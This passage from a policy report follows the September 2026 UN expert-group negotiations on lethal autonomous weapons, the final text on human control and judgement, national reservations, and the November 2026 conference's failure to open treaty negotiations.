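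The four terms were cut during the final negotiations. On 4 September, the last day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that resistance from the two countries had put any agreement in doubt. The Washington Post later published an account of the talks, citing documents and three people familiar with them. According to 谭's summary of that account, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions in a closed meeting, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil-society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

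Xinhua had an obvious interest in repeating a story that embarrassed Washington, but other sources support its main points. Human Rights Watch also names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Their reasons are less clear, because the meeting was closed. The American directive contains provisions similar to the ones that were dropped, so the United States presumably does not want unpredictable weapons. Its comments on 3 September suggest that it did not want a technical standard to look like international law. Russia appears to object more broadly, since it sees no need for any additional restrictions.

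### What the adopted report contains

Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists their final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch says the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and that it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Türkiye, in a statement a few hours before the adoption, quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment", so the word order that Israel preferred had apparently prevailed.

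The group also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. According to Human Rights Watch, it narrowed the relevant law from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider. Norway had read similar wording in an American proposal as including human rights law, to the extent that it applies in war.

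News reports appear to contradict Human Rights Watch about human control. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says that states dropped a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, says that wording on human control was removed from the text. The accounts are compatible if states kept the general requirement and deleted a more specific passage.

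The most likely candidate is the measure that called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The United States had objected to this on 1 September and proposed assessing the weapon's anticipated effects instead. The measure never clearly required a person to approve each target, since a commander could have made the assessment before launch. Deleting it weakened the text, but the drafts had never contained a rule requiring remote control.

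The adopted text probably keeps the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects. The chair mentioned no change to the prohibition in paragraph 32 when he went through his changes on 3 September, and the next day Türkiye still listed that paragraph among those that use the word "must". After the adoption, the chair said that the agreed elements include prohibitions, and that the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. These statements don't include the final wording of the prohibition, so states may have adjusted it.

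| | 2019 | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | Human responsibility and a responsible chain of command | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| **Anticipating effects** | Consider the risk of civilian casualties | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | The same prohibition | Prohibition probably kept; people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |
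| **Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability** | Not required by name | Not required by name | All four | None |

A smaller change also affects predictability. The July draft would have required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. The chair replaced this with a requirement that people be able to understand them, explaining that actual understanding is hard to ensure. Under the new wording, a clear manual might be enough even if the commander had not read it.

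The adopted text therefore keeps the core of assured predictability, that nobody may launch a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. It drops the drafts' requirement that the weapon itself behave predictably and reliably. Neither the adopted text nor the drafts specify whether 300 successful trials are enough or 3,000 are needed, but the drafts' wording would have made that question harder to avoid.

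### Türkiye's reservations and the ICRC's aims

Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that it read into the record. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that every "must" in the text applies to a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. This matters for Türkiye because it has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on attacks. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

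These conditions are Türkiye's own interpretation and do not bind other countries. But they show that a government can join the same consensus as Austria, which wants a treaty, while believing it has accepted very little.

The ICRC's aims are almost the opposite of Türkiye's, but the two agree about constant control. The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Like Türkiye, the ICRC regards this as existing law. Unlike Türkiye, it wants states to make the measures compulsory and to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027 that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the targets of others to objects that are military by nature.

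States therefore disagree mainly about whether to turn general duties into specific rules. Without specific rules, each army will decide for itself whether a nine-hour search over a populated area is lawful, and other governments will find it hard to show that the army decided wrongly.

### The November mandate

The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse their text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, warning that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". On the third day of the conference, the ICRC warned states that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

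The conference did not agree to open the treaty negotiations that the majority of states wanted. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) calls the outcome a "minimal consensus". The conference told the expert group to continue drafting rules until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it left the group to recommend whether those rules will be legally binding.

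The group is now drafting an instrument without knowing whether it will be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Some governments may be more willing to accept precise limits because they can still hope the limits will not bind them. But if the group keeps deciding by consensus, a single country will be able to block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028.

The majority could instead negotiate elsewhere, which Russia has called counterproductive. In the 1990s, governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines went outside that forum to agree on the 1997 landmine treaty. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.
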